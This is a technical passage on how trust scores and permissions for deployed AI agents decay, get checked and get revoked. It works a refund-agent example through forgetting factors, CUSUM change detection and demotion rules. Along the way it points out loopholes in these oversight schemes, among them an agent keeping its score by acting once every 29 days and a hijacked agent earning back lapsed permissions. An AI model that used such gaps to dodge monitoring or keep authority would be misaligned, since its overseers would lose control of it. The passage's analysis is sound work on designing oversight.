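At least five different rules are called decay, and they affect an idle agent very differently. The last column of the table assumes a 30-day half-life for the two rules whose half-life is measured in days.

| Rule | What it reduces | When | After 60 days without work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting factor | Weight of old outcomes | At each new observation | No change |
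| Calendar decay | Weight of old outcomes | As days pass | A quarter of the weight is left |
| Rolling window | Old outcomes, from full weight to none | At each new observation | No change |
| Drift to a baseline | The trust score itself | As days pass without an observation | The score has moved three-quarters of the way to the baseline |
| Withdrawal of unused permissions | The agent's permissions | After a set period without use | Depends on whether the period is in days or actions |

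AWS's rolling window of 50 actions has the same limit on effective evidence as a forgetting factor of λ = 0.98, but a failure in the window counts in full for 50 actions and then disappears. With the forgetting factor, the failure still has 36% of its weight after 50 actions and continues to fade. The window can therefore raise a score suddenly when the agent has done nothing unusual. An agent with one failure in its last 50 actions goes from 98% to 100% when that failure drops out.

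Calendar decay takes several forms. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running agents over long periods, halves its confidence in a stored fact every 30 days. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a gentler rule for the notes that coding agents share. A note gets one point out of ten for being recent, keeps the full point for 30 days, and then loses it gradually until the note is two years old. Age alone can therefore lower a note's score by at most one point. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) points out that some models derived from the Beta model apply the forgetting factor once per period, which places them between decay by number of observations and decay by calendar time.

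These schemes also differ in what they accept as renewal. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) scores skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. In its simulation, an unmaintained skill's score fell from 0.85 to 0.35 in 90 days, while skills updated weekly stayed above 0.70 for the full 180 days. An update shows that someone is looking after the skill, which is weaker evidence than a record of the skill working correctly. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* is stricter because its system strengthens a memory only when there is new evidence, not when the memory is consulted.

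"Decay" sometimes describes the opposite effect, where newer evidence loses weight. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) uses a "decay factor" that shrinks the effect of each new signal as an agent's history grows. Each agent starts with a trust of 1 and is blocked from writing or deleting once its trust falls below 0.3. By the paper's formula, 27 pieces of flagged content are enough to block a new agent, but blocking one that still has a trust of 1 after 1,000 signals takes about 290. A long history thus makes the score slower to react, which a forgetting factor is supposed to prevent.

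### Why an idle agent's score hardly moves

Suppose the refund agent has 190 correct refunds and 10 incorrect ones when the retailer switches it off for the season. The scheme uses calendar decay with a half-life of 30 days.

| Days idle | Successes | Failures | Mean | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 95 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
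| 90 | 23.75 | 1.25 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The weighted success rate is 95% in every row, because halving both totals leaves their ratio unchanged. The mean falls slightly, but only because the notional success and failure in the Beta model keep their full weight while the observed counts shrink. Decay mainly increases the uncertainty, which reduces the lower bound.

A retailer that requires a mean of at least 0.90 would therefore let the agent resume at its old trust level after three months away. If the retailer required a lower bound of at least 0.90 instead, the agent would lose that level after about a month. Calendar decay has little effect on an idle agent unless its trust level depends on a lower bound or on the amount of evidence.

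A forgetting factor has a similar effect on a working agent. While the agent's success rate stays the same, forgetting makes the weighted rate fluctuate more but doesn't change the level it fluctuates around. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) derives this for a scheme in which the starting values fade too, showing that the forgetting factor cancels out of the formula for the level at which trust settles. The weighted rate moves only when new outcomes differ from old ones, and the choice of λ depends on how fast it should move then.

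### When decay and thresholds collide

Decay limits how much evidence an agent can have. If an operator sets the decay rate and the minimum-observation requirement separately, the requirement may be impossible to meet.

Demonstrating a 99% success rate takes 299 clean observations. Effective evidence can reach 299 only if its limit, 1/(1 − λ), is higher than 299, so λ must exceed about 0.9967, which corresponds to a half-life of about 207 observations. If evidence decays any faster, an agent that makes no mistakes will still never qualify.

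Decay slower than this still lengthens the agent's wait, because early successes fade while later ones accumulate. After *n* clean observations, the effective evidence is (1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ). Setting this equal to 299 and solving for *n* gives the number of clean observations the agent needs.

| λ | Half-life (observations) | Limit on effective evidence | Clean observations needed to reach 299 |
|---|---|---|---|
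| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | Impossible |
| 0.997 | 231 | 333 | 757 |
| 0.998 | 346 | 500 | 456 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 356 |
| 1 (no decay) | None | None | 299 |

The same thing can happen with a lenient threshold. Schachter's rule needs only 12 approvals, because it accepts an uncertainty of up to 0.15. With λ = 0.9, which Jøsang and Ismail used in their simulations, uncertainty never falls below 2/12, or about 0.17. If an operator combined the two, no agent could ever act alone, and the reason would not be apparent from either rule by itself.

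With calendar decay, the limit on effective evidence depends on how often the agent acts. If *a* observations arrive each day and the half-life is *H* days, effective evidence levels off at about *aH*/ln 2. With a half-life of 30 days, an agent that takes 20 actions a day levels off at about 866 effective observations, and one that takes 2 a day levels off at about 87. The first agent passes 299 after 18 days, but the second never reaches it, however long it works without a mistake.

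An agent needs more than about 7 checked actions a day to reach 299, and agents slightly above that rate take a long time. At 8 a day, it takes 86 days, compared with 37 if nothing decayed. Because only checked actions count, an agent that pays 300 refunds a day will not reach 299 if staff check only two of them each day.

An agent can also lose a level it has already earned if the scheme has the same requirement for keeping a level as for reaching it. Suppose the refund agent has built up its 866 effective observations and then business slows to 2 refunds a day. Its effective evidence falls below 299 after about eight weeks, although it has made no mistakes.

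This outcome is in one sense right, since two refunds a day provide little recent evidence about a 99% success rate, but the operator should choose it deliberately. An agent with 2 actions a day can meet a requirement of 299 only if the half-life is more than 104 days. The operator could also accept a lower demonstrated success rate at that trust level, or collect more evidence by running the agent on test cases.

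Alternatively, the retailer could apply the requirement of 299 to an undecayed count and use the decayed score to check that the agent still performs well. A rarely used agent can then qualify eventually, but partly on the basis of old refunds, which are good evidence only if the agent and its work haven't changed much since.

### A draft rule for inactivity

In *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, Sato (2026) proposes a rule that acts directly on the score. Sato submitted the document as an individual Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's main standards body. It is a proposal, not an adopted standard, and expires in March 2027.

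Sato scores each agent from 0 to 1 on five things: whether its stated confidence matches its results, whether it asks for help at the right moments, how often it reaches its goals, how rarely it has to undo its own actions, and how well it adapts after a refusal. Every score starts at a recommended baseline of 0.5. A score with no new evidence drifts back towards the baseline. The default half-life is 30 days for reaching goals and avoiding reversals, 45 days for asking for help and adapting, and 60 days for matching confidence to results.

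If the drift follows an exponential curve, a score that starts at *s* will after *t* days be

0.5 + (*s* − 0.5) · 2^(−*t*/*H*)

Sato's rule lowers a score much faster than shrinking the evidence does. Under the Beta model, the agent with 190 correct refunds and 10 incorrect ones goes from a mean of 0.95 to 0.94 after 30 idle days. Under Sato's rule, with a half-life of 30 days, a score of 0.95 falls to about 0.72 in the same 30 days. The Beta mean needs around 200 days to fall that far. Sato writes that a score based on few sessions decays faster than one based on many, but the default half-lives depend only on the kind of score. If an operator leaves them fixed, a score based on 20 sessions decays at the same rate as one based on 2,000.

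In Sato's example, a travel-booking agent completes 30 sessions and then stops for 45 days, or one and a half half-lives. Its score for reaching goals falls from 0.87 to 0.685, which halves the distance to the baseline only once. An exponential curve would give 0.63. The draft permits either figure because it requires only that the distance shrink by *at least* half within each half-life. The combined score falls from 0.87 to 0.71, and the agent keeps its level because no score crosses the threshold for a reduction.

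In this scheme, decay affects the agent's authority only indirectly, by lowering its scores, which may trigger a recommendation to reduce that authority. A person normally decides on these recommendations, though an operator can let the system apply the least urgent ones automatically. If decay has lowered any score by more than 0.2 from its peak, the system must also tell whoever next issues the agent's credentials. In the example, two of the five scores have fallen that far.

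Two of the draft's rules conflict when a score is below the baseline. One forbids the score from rising without new evidence, and the other makes it drift up towards the baseline over time. If the second rule takes precedence, a bad agent can regain trust by doing nothing. With a half-life of 30 days, its score would rise from 0.2 to 0.43 in two idle months. The first rule seems safer, since two months of inactivity are no evidence of improvement.

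Any new evidence also restarts the half-life period. The draft doesn't specify how much a score must fall before that period ends, so an implementation could leave the score unchanged until day 30 and still comply. An agent that completed one short session every 29 days would then never lose any of its score.

Promotion requires at least 20 sessions for each score, and the draft specifies no decay for that count. This avoids the conflict described above, because even a little-used agent will eventually reach 20. But 20 sessions is a low threshold. Even if all 20 go well, the 95% lower bound on the agent's success rate is only 0.87. The draft's main protection is that a person must approve every promotion.

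### When an approval expires

An operator may care less about the agent's score than about whether an earlier decision to trust it still holds. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, model this as confidence in a decision, given the evidence for it. The decision is justified while confidence is above a threshold, which the organisation sets in advance according to the stakes. Without new evidence, confidence after *t* days is roughly

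*C*₀ · *e*^(−*kt*)

where *C*₀ is the confidence at the time of the decision and *k* is the rate of decay. (They write this rate as λ, but it is a rate per unit of time and not a forgetting factor.) Confidence can fall although the agent is as good as ever, because the evidence describes conditions that may no longer exist.

The retailer can use the formula to set a date for its next review. If it starts with a confidence of 0.95, needs at least 0.80, and assumes a half-life of 69 days, it should review the decision after 17 days. With a half-life of one year, it could wait 90 days.

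The date of the first review also depends on the level toward which confidence decays. Srivastava and Sah write that confidence without renewal approaches the level it would have with no evidence, but their formula always goes to zero. Their description matches the formula only if confidence without evidence is zero. If the retailer's confidence without evidence would be 0.5, a curve that levels off there puts the first review at 40 days instead of 17.

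Srivastava and Sah call the exponential form illustrative and say they haven't derived it. Real evidence often loses its value in jumps, for example when a regulation changes or a competing system appears. They recommend timing reviews by measured decay rather than by the calendar. By their estimate, approval of a stable classifier might last for years, while an agent in a shifting market may need new approval within weeks. Until an operator has measured how fast its evidence ages, it can't follow this advice, and a half-life of 30 days is a guess.

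*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) applies the same exponential formula to an agent's certified robustness and describes the loss as slow at first and faster later, but exponential decay is fastest at the start. With a half-life of 69 days, it removes 26% of the starting value in the first 30 days and only 6% between days 150 and 180. An operator who wants recent certificates to keep their value needs a different curve, such as one that stays flat for a month before it falls. The paper also proposes random audits that become more likely the longer an agent has gone without one. These are more useful here because an audit, unlike decay, produces new evidence.

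### Permissions that nobody uses

An agent can keep a permission it no longer needs. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, model agents that gain authority by producing evidence, up to a limit the user sets in advance. An agent in this model may give up authority at any time, but nothing makes it do so. Evidence that once justified a permission continues to justify it, so the agent has no reason to request less. Its authority therefore rises until it reaches the limit and stays there.

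Their remedy is to withdraw any permission that the agent hasn't used within a set number of steps, or since the task last entered a new phase. Suppose the retailer's agent earned the right to change delivery addresses during the Christmas rush and hasn't needed it since. The permission brings no benefit in March, but someone who hijacks the agent could use it to redirect parcels. Removing it doesn't require judging the agent's work or lowering its score.

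As Zhang and Zhang acknowledge, withdrawing permissions as evidence ages reduces the authority an agent usually has, but not the worst that could happen. An agent can regain a lost permission by repeating whatever earned it, so an attacker who controls the agent and can make it produce that evidence can still reach everything below the fixed limit.

Letting permissions lapse when they go unused causes trouble with rare tasks. If a retailer's agent changes an address once in every 500 actions on average, and the permission lapses after 200 actions without use, it will have lapsed two times out of three when a customer next needs it. The retailer could set a longer period for rare tasks that are easy to reverse, and ask a person to approve the dangerous ones each time.

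### The case against decay

If neither the agent nor its work has changed, a refund from last year is as informative as one from today, and decay discards that information. A record of 3,000 clean refunds is good evidence that an agent's success rate is above 99.9%. With λ = 0.98, the same record can't establish a rate above 94%. ElSalamouny and colleagues showed that when an agent's success rate never changes, the estimate's error shrinks to zero only as λ approaches 1, the value at which nothing is forgotten.

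A small experiment suggests that mild forgetting costs little, at least in one setting. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language models negotiated with each other repeatedly and used the Beta model to judge which of the others were adversaries. The forgetting factor was 0.9 per round of negotiation. Recalculating the scores with other factors gave these results:

| Forgetting factor | Adversaries detected | Misidentification rate | Trust separation |
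|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.5% | 3.9% | 0.178 |
| 0.7 | 89.8% | 2.5% | 0.218 |
| 0.9 | 91.0% | 2.0% | 0.271 |
| 1.0 (no forgetting) | 89.8% | 2.0% | 0.296 |

Heavy forgetting clearly did worse, because it kept too little evidence to move trust far from its starting point. But a setting of 0.9 beat no forgetting by only 1.2 percentage points. The models also never negotiated under the alternative scores, so the results don't show how those scores would have affected their behavior.

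The more serious objection is that decay shortens the effective record, and only a long record can reveal rare failures. Suppose an agent makes a costly mistake once in every 300 refunds. With λ = 0.98, each mistake loses half its weight after 34 refunds and practically all of it by the time the next one comes. For almost nine-tenths of the time, the agent's weighted record contains less than half a failure. The operator sees a nearly perfect agent with occasional lapses, although it fails at a steady rate.

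Giving older evidence less weight also brings back the problem of unlimited retries, because the tests that allow constant checking work only if every failure permanently counts in full.

An operator who knows when something changed can avoid some of the drawbacks of continuous decay. It can discount the older evidence at that point, for instance after an update to the agent, and otherwise leave the record alone. Continuous decay is more useful for changes that nobody announces.

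### Slower decay for failures

One reply to the second objection is to let failures fade more slowly than successes. The retailer might use λ = 0.98 for successes and 0.995 for failures. A failure would then keep 61% of its weight after 100 more refunds instead of 13%, and 22% after 300 instead of almost nothing.

This changes what the score means. The limits on effective evidence are now 50 for successes and 200 for failures, so in the long run each failure counts four times as much as a success. For an agent with a true success rate *p*, the weighted success rate settles around

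*p* / [*p* + 4(1 − *p*)]

An agent that is right 95% of the time scores only 0.83. It has to be right about 98.7% of the time to keep a score of 0.95. The retailer may want a standard that strict, but a threshold chosen for ordinary success rates would become much stricter without anyone deciding to change it.

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* gets a similar result by giving failures extra weight from the start. When a failure counts triple, an agent with a success rate of 0.9 settles at a score of 0.75. Extra weight makes the score drop sharply at the moment of failure, whereas slower decay leaves the initial drop unchanged and delays the recovery.

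Decaying failures more slowly than successes works badly when decay follows calendar time. Suppose successes have a half-life of 30 days and failures one of 120. After 240 days, the record of the idle agent with 190 successes and 10 failures has shrunk to 0.74 successes and 2.5 failures, and its mean is 0.33. An agent that was right 95% of the time now ranks below a newcomer, which starts at 0.5, even though it has done nothing in the meantime. An operator who wants failures to last longer should therefore decay the whole record with each new observation instead of each day, so that only further work changes the balance.

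Severe failures are simpler to handle without relying on the score. Sato's draft blocks promotion for 30 days after any strongly negative event, however good the scores are. Thirty days is short for an event that might happen once a year, but an operator can extend the block or keep it in place until a person has reviewed the cause. The reviewer needs the original record. *Springdrift* leaves its stored values unchanged and calculates decay only when it reads them. A trust scheme can do the same with its observations, so that an old failure stops affecting the daily score but remains available to whoever decides on the next promotion.

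## How quickly trust should follow a change in behaviour

Suppose the refund agent gets 98% of refunds right, then without warning starts getting only 90% right. The retailer's scheme demotes it when its weighted success rate falls below 94%. Choosing the forgetting factor λ means trading delay against false alarms. A λ that gives the scheme a shorter memory leads it to demote the agent sooner after the drop, but also makes it more likely to demote a good agent after a run of bad luck.

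### Delay and false alarms

After *n* refunds at the new rate, the older outcomes hold a share λⁿ of the total weight. For an agent with a long record, and leaving out the Beta model's notional success and failure, the expected weighted success rate is

0.90 + 0.08 · λⁿ

The estimate drops below 0.94, midway between the old rate and the new one, once λⁿ is less than one half. The delay is therefore one half-life. At λ = 0.98 that is 35 refunds, of which the agent gets about 3.5 wrong. At λ = 0.998 it is 347 refunds, of which the agent gets about 35 wrong.

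A steady agent's weighted rate also moves, because chance failures enter it and fade. An outcome that is *k* refunds old makes up a share (1 − λ)λᵏ of the estimate. Adding up the squares of these shares gives (1 − λ)/(1 + λ), so the variance of the estimate is

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

where *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a single outcome. For an agent that is right 98% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.014 at λ = 0.98 and 0.004 at λ = 0.998. The demotion line is 0.04 below the agent's true rate, which is 2.8 standard deviations in the first case and 9 in the second.

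The first agent falls below the line about 1.2% of the time, rather than the roughly 0.2% a normal curve would predict, because failures are rare and each one moves the estimate a long way. At λ = 0.98 the scheme demotes an agent once its faded failures add up to more than 3, and an agent that never gets any worse reaches that point after about 1,000 refunds on average. If it handles 100 refunds a day, it loses its trust level within about two weeks. At λ = 0.998 the faded failures average 10 and would have to add up to more than 30, which practically never happens.

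The retailer can also raise the line from 94% to 96.5%, which at λ = 0.998 cuts the expected delay from 347 refunds to 104. A steady agent still dips below the higher line less than once in 10,000 refunds. However, the higher line would also catch an agent that slips only to 96%, which the retailer may have found acceptable.

### Choosing the length of the memory

With the line at 94%, the short memory prevents about 31 wrong refunds each time the agent's behaviour deteriorates, but causes about one wrongful demotion per 1,000 refunds. If a wrong refund costs $50 and a wrongful demotion costs $100 in staff time, preventing 31 wrong refunds saves $1,550, the cost of 15.5 wrongful demotions. The short memory is then cheaper if the agent's behaviour deteriorates more than once every 15,500 refunds. If a wrongful demotion costs $500, the short memory is cheaper only if the behaviour deteriorates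 more than once every 3,100 refunds.

A rough general rule comes from the average squared error of the estimate. Let *N* = 1/(1 − λ), the limit on effective evidence. Chance contributes about *p*(1 − *p*)/2*N* to the error, which shrinks as the memory grows. A shift of size Δ contributes a total of about Δ²*N*/2 while the old outcomes fade, which grows with the memory. If a shift comes once in every *R* refunds, the error is smallest at

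*N* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)*R*) / Δ

For an agent with a 98% success rate and shifts of 0.08, the memory length *N* should be 1.75√*R*, where *R* is the average number of refunds between shifts. If the agent shifts once in 5,000 refunds, *N* should be about 124, or λ = 0.992. If it shifts once in 500,000, *N* should be about 1,240, so the memory should be only ten times as long when shifts are a hundred times rarer. An operator who considers lag four times as bad as noise should halve *N*.

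Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, found the same square root in a harder problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly picks one of several slot machines with unknown payout rates and sees only that machine's payout. He loses money by sticking with a machine that merely looks best or by testing the others too often.

In their version, the payout rates jump at unknown times. They analysed two methods, both of which play the machine with the highest plausible payout rate given its recent results. The discounted method applies a forgetting factor to those results, and the sliding-window method uses only the last τ plays. For *T* plays, *J* jumps and payouts between 0 and 1, their error bounds recommend

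λ = 1 − ¼√(*J*/*T*) and τ = 2√(*T* ln *T* / *J*)

With 10,000 plays and two jumps in the rates, the discounted method should limit its effective evidence to about 283 plays, and the window should hold about 429. If the rates never jump, the window should cover the whole history.

They also proved that once jumps are possible, no method can guarantee that the gambler's expected loss, compared with always playing the best machine, grows more slowly than the square root of the number of plays. When nothing changes, the loss can grow as slowly as the logarithm. Both forgetting methods come within a logarithmic factor of the square-root limit if the gambler knows in advance how many jumps to expect.

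Garivier and Moulines simulated 10,000 plays on three machines, one of which rose from a 40% to a 90% payout rate after 3,000 plays and fell back after 5,000. The standard method, which never discounts old results, switched to that machine quickly because it had played the machine too few times to have a precise estimate of its rate. It was very slow to leave after the rate fell, because the many good results it had accumulated kept its estimate high. The discounted and windowed methods adapted quickly. Their performance was nearly equal, both here and in a second simulation where the rates rose and fell smoothly.

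The fall after 5,000 plays closely resembles the retailer's problem, because in both cases a long good record delays the reaction to a decline. The settings transfer less well. For one shift in 5,000, the bandit formula gives 283 and the squared-error rule gives 124, because the bandit formula is designed to limit the loss from picking the wrong machine and does not factor in the size of the shift. An operator can rely on the square-root relationship but has to work out the multiplier from its own costs.

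### Forgetting only after a change

An alternative to steady decay is to keep every observation at full weight while testing for a change in behaviour, and to discard the older record only when the test signals one. The classic test is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test works like Wald's sequential test, except that its score can't fall below zero, so a long good record doesn't build up credit against later failures. For example, a retailer might set a normal success rate of 98% and a bad one of 90% for an agent that issues refunds. A wrong refund is five times as likely at the bad rate as at the normal one (0.10/0.02), and a correct refund is slightly less likely (0.90/0.98). The logarithms of these ratios, scaled and rounded, give the points for each outcome. Each wrong refund adds 19 points to the score, and each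 correct one subtracts 1. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold, here 40.

| Refunds | Outcome | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Correct | 0 |
| 11 | Wrong | 19 |
| 12–30 | Correct | 0 |
| 31 | Wrong | 19 |
| 32–36 | Correct | 14 |
| 37 | Wrong | 33 |
| 38–41 | Correct | 29 |
| 42 | Wrong | 48: alarm |

The first failure has no lasting effect, because 19 correct refunds cancel it. The next three come close together and set off the alarm. The score was last at zero after refund 30, so the best guess is that the change came just after that. The retailer discards refunds 1 to 30 and starts a new record with the last 12, of which 9 were correct. That 75% is too low an estimate of the agent's new rate, because the retained stretch always begins and ends with a failure. Starting the new record from refund 43 would be fairer.

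The next table compares this test with steady decay for an agent whose accuracy falls from 98% to 90%. The CUSUM delays assume that the score is zero when the accuracy falls.

| Rule | Average refunds before a wrongful alarm | Average refunds to react to the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Decay, λ = 0.98, line at 94% | about 1,000 | 35 |
| CUSUM, threshold 40 | 990 | 37 |
| CUSUM, threshold 57 | 4,100 | 53 |
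| CUSUM, threshold 100 | about 150,000 | 96 |
| Decay, λ = 0.998, line at 94% | practically never | 347 |

At the same rate of false alarms, the first two rules respond equally fast. CUSUM's advantage is that the agent's record keeps growing between alarms, whereas under decay at λ = 0.98 it levels off at 50 refunds' worth of evidence.

A false alarm does more harm under CUSUM, though, because it erases the whole record. At a threshold of 40, a good agent loses its record about once in 1,000 refunds, which is too often for an operator who needs long records. Each 8-point increase in the threshold roughly doubles the time between false alarms and adds only about 8 refunds to the delay. Alternatively, the operator can let an alarm trigger a review and discard the record only if the review confirms a change in behaviour.

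This version of the test detects only declines. To detect improvements, the retailer would need a second score that rises with correct refunds. An alarm from that score would erase old failures, so it deserves more caution than one that erases old successes.

### Sudden shifts, slow drift and sparse data

The two rules also perform alike when behaviour collapses. If the agent's success rate drops to 50% overnight, both λ = 0.98 and a CUSUM threshold of 40 detect the drop after about six refunds. Change detection then has the advantage, because the agent's behaviour has really changed and the older evidence is out of date.

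Slow drift has no clear starting point for a new record. Suppose the success rate falls evenly from 98% to 90% over 1,000 refunds, passing 94% halfway. Ignoring random variation, the weighted rate falls below 94% after about 550 refunds at λ = 0.98 and about 920 at λ = 0.998. The CUSUM score starts to climb only when the failure rate passes 5%, after 375 refunds, and reaches 40, which triggers the alarm, after about 600. That is reasonably prompt, but whichever date the retailer then picks as the start of the new record, the record will mix better and worse behaviour.

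CUSUM is weakest when a decline stops short of the bad rate it was set up to detect. An agent that slips from 98% to 96% still earns slightly more deductions than points, and at a threshold of 100 it can process well over 1,000 refunds before an alarm. The rate over its full record hardly changes either. After 5,000 refunds at 98% and 1,000 at 96%, that rate is 97.7%, while the weighted rate at λ = 0.998 would be 96.3%, much closer to the agent's current 96%.

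Both rules respond slowly when data is sparse. An agent that handles two refunds a day takes 18 days to produce the about 35 observations that either rule needs. While the agent is idle, the CUSUM score doesn't change and the old record keeps its full weight, however much else may have changed. Calendar decay at least makes the estimate less certain. Neither method shows whether the agent still works, but the retailer can check by running a batch of test refunds before the agent resumes.

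Checking few of an agent's actions is as harmful as the agent taking few actions. If the agent pays 300 refunds a day and staff check 20 of them, it takes staff less than two days to check 35. By then the agent has paid about 525 refunds at its new error rate, and more than 50 of them were wrong. For a busy agent, checking more refunds may reduce losses more than any change to λ.

### How much deployed agents change

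How quickly trust should follow a change in behaviour depends on how often and how much agents' reliability changes in practice, and few measurements of this have been published. The most direct come from a preliminary working paper, *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), which followed an agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews in 14 batches on nine aspects, such as delays, interruptions and frozen video.

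The agent improved by 0.53 standard deviations of the interview scores over the period, mostly in a few steps. One step came with a software release in April and another with releases in late July. The largest came in late May, when the firm's change log recorded no release. Once Zhang and Esposito allowed for these steps, the remaining variation was consistent with an agent that didn't change. This fits Srivastava and Sah's view that evidence tends to lose its value in jumps, and it favours change detection. Critical failures, such as lost data or a dropped session, changed more gradually than the overall score, rising from 2.8% of interviews to 6.3% in May and falling to 2.5% by August.

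Most of the improvement did not show in the raw scores because a stricter reviewer joined in May. This reviewer marked interviews from the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer did. From early May to August, the raw average rose by only 0.13, while the average adjusted for reviewers rose by 0.48. Decay and CUSUM would both have treated the new reviewer's lower scores as a change in the agent. Zhang and Esposito could separate the reviewer's effect from the agent's improvement only because both reviewers scored part of every batch from then on.

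They also estimated that if the firm stopped checking and released nothing new, after about five weeks it could no longer tell whether the agent had changed by as much as it did around the April release. The plausible range is 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches provide little information about how fast something drifts. The interviewees also included more software engineers by May, so some of the measured change may come from them rather than the agent.

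The paper's model includes another square root, for the best interval between evaluations:

*h* = √(2*c* / *κq*)

where *c* is the cost of a batch of checks, *κ* measures the loss from acting on an inaccurate estimate, and *q* is the variance that drift adds each week. If *q* is four times as large, the firm should check twice as often. Zhang and Esposito didn't know the firm's costs and so couldn't say whether its fortnightly checks were too frequent or too rare.

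Other studies track the language models that agents run on, but not the agents' tools, instructions or customers. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on about 100 everyday tasks, up to once a day, for two weeks in August 2026. Scores changed enough from day to day to reorder the ranking, but no model showed a consistent trend. *GardenBench* suggests that models may both improve and degrade after release. However, chance could produce the same pattern. Scores fluctuated most for two DeepSeek models. These models took only the text tasks, so one changed answer moved their average nearly three times as far as it would on the full set.

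Some of the variation in an agent's performance may be regular. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in its performance. If an agent's work shows similar rhythms, a trust estimate based on only the last day or two would rise and fall with them, and the scheme might demote the agent at the same point every week.

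Behaviour can also change suddenly. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models on one prediction task for 18 months and found that accuracy changed sharply within a single day in November 2024, when the provider updated the service.

Two papers on agent decline do not measure how quickly an agent's behaviour changes over calendar time. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects a 42% fall in task success among long-running agents, but the figure comes from a simulation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports that success on an agentic task fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero within sixteen steps. That decline happens within one task, and could recur identically each day without the agent changing between tasks.

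Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) provide the best available figure for how often online model services change without notice, in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 services and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible first words or word fragments of its reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes that the providers hadn't announced, or 0.86 per service per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 at one provider to zero at OpenAI, whose services were tracked for a combined total of almost seven years.

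If the retailer's agent shifted at the average rate and staff checked 100 refunds a day, a shift would occur about once every 42,000 checked refunds. For shifts of 0.08, the squared-error rule then gives an *N* of about 360, or λ = 0.997. These values are a starting point at best, because Chauvin and colleagues detected changes in output, which need not make any answer worse, let alone lower a success rate by eight points. The agent's success rate can also fall while the model stays the same, for example when customers start asking for something new. After a year or two of checked refunds, the retailer's own record will give better estimates of *R* and Δ than any of these studies.

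## Slow promotion and fast demotion

Many trust schemes demote an agent faster than they promote it. AWS promotes an agent only after its score has held up for a whole window of actions, but demotes it immediately for a safety failure. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for personal assistants that serve one user over a long period, requires good performance over several review cycles before a promotion and demotes automatically after one verified incident. In Malik's *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), agents that repair faults in a large cloud provider's network need sustained good results on every performance measure to move up a level. They drop a level for any type of fault in which their failure rate crosses a limit.

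### The argument for asymmetry

The usual argument for demoting agents faster than promoting them is that too much trust can lose money or data for good, while too little mostly wastes staff time. Suppose the refund agent handles 100 refunds a day, saves $2 on each, and would lose $200 on each if someone hijacked it. Taking away its autonomy for a day costs $200, and leaving it alone for a day while hijacked costs $20,000, so a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of a hijack is above 1%. Even if only one alert in 50 is real, pausing for a day after each of the 50 costs $10,000 in staff time and prevents $20,000 in losses.

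This calculation justifies a strict standard, but the same standard applies to both promotion and demotion. An agent with a 2% chance of being hijacked shouldn't act alone, whether it already holds that trust level or is applying for it. Part of the difference in speed comes from the evidence itself, because one wrong refund cancels out about 39 correct ones in Wald's test. Even a rule with a single standard therefore tends to demote an agent quickly and promote it slowly.

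The case for demoting even faster is that the operator can reverse a wrongful demotion but often can't reverse harm the agent does. Demoting the agent gives staff time to find out what happened. If they find nothing wrong, this reason no longer applies, and the agent could return to its old level the same day. Making a cleared agent earn its level again from the beginning needs some other justification.

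*Incentive-Responsive Agents* argues for slow promotion for a separate reason, which is that it keeps an agent's authority in proportion to the evidence about it, so mistakes do little damage while the agent is still new.

Some language models show a similar asymmetry in how they trust each other. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how often agents spent resources to check a teammate's work. The more capable models checked a proven teammate 60–85% less. After a teammate failed, they took longer to trust it again than they had taken to trust it at first, and failures close together reduced trust for longer than the same number spread out. Models that kept checking everything were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust, so too little trust can make a task fail as well as slow it down. The experiment doesn't show that regaining trust slowly is the best policy.

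### When sudden withdrawal does harm

Fast demotion is worthwhile only if taking authority away is safe and causes little disruption. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares the ways people stop dangerous machines. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, and doing so is usually safe, although the jolt can injure riders. In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat and pressure under control, so an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Trained operators therefore have to shut the plant down in a set order. On a railway, stopping one train affects all the trains behind it.

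Perez points out that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. If the refund agent loses its permissions halfway through an exchange, it may have ordered the replacement without recording the return. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request it has already submitted. Revocation can block a second request, but staff still have to find out whether the first one went through.

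*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes a partial remedy. The system numbers each version of an agent's authority and attaches the current number to every action it approves. In the paper's example, a trade approved under version 41 is still in a queue when the agent's trading limit shrinks and version 42 begins. A checkpoint in front of the broker rejects the trade because it carries the old number. This stops actions that are still waiting, but can't recall a trade that has already gone through.

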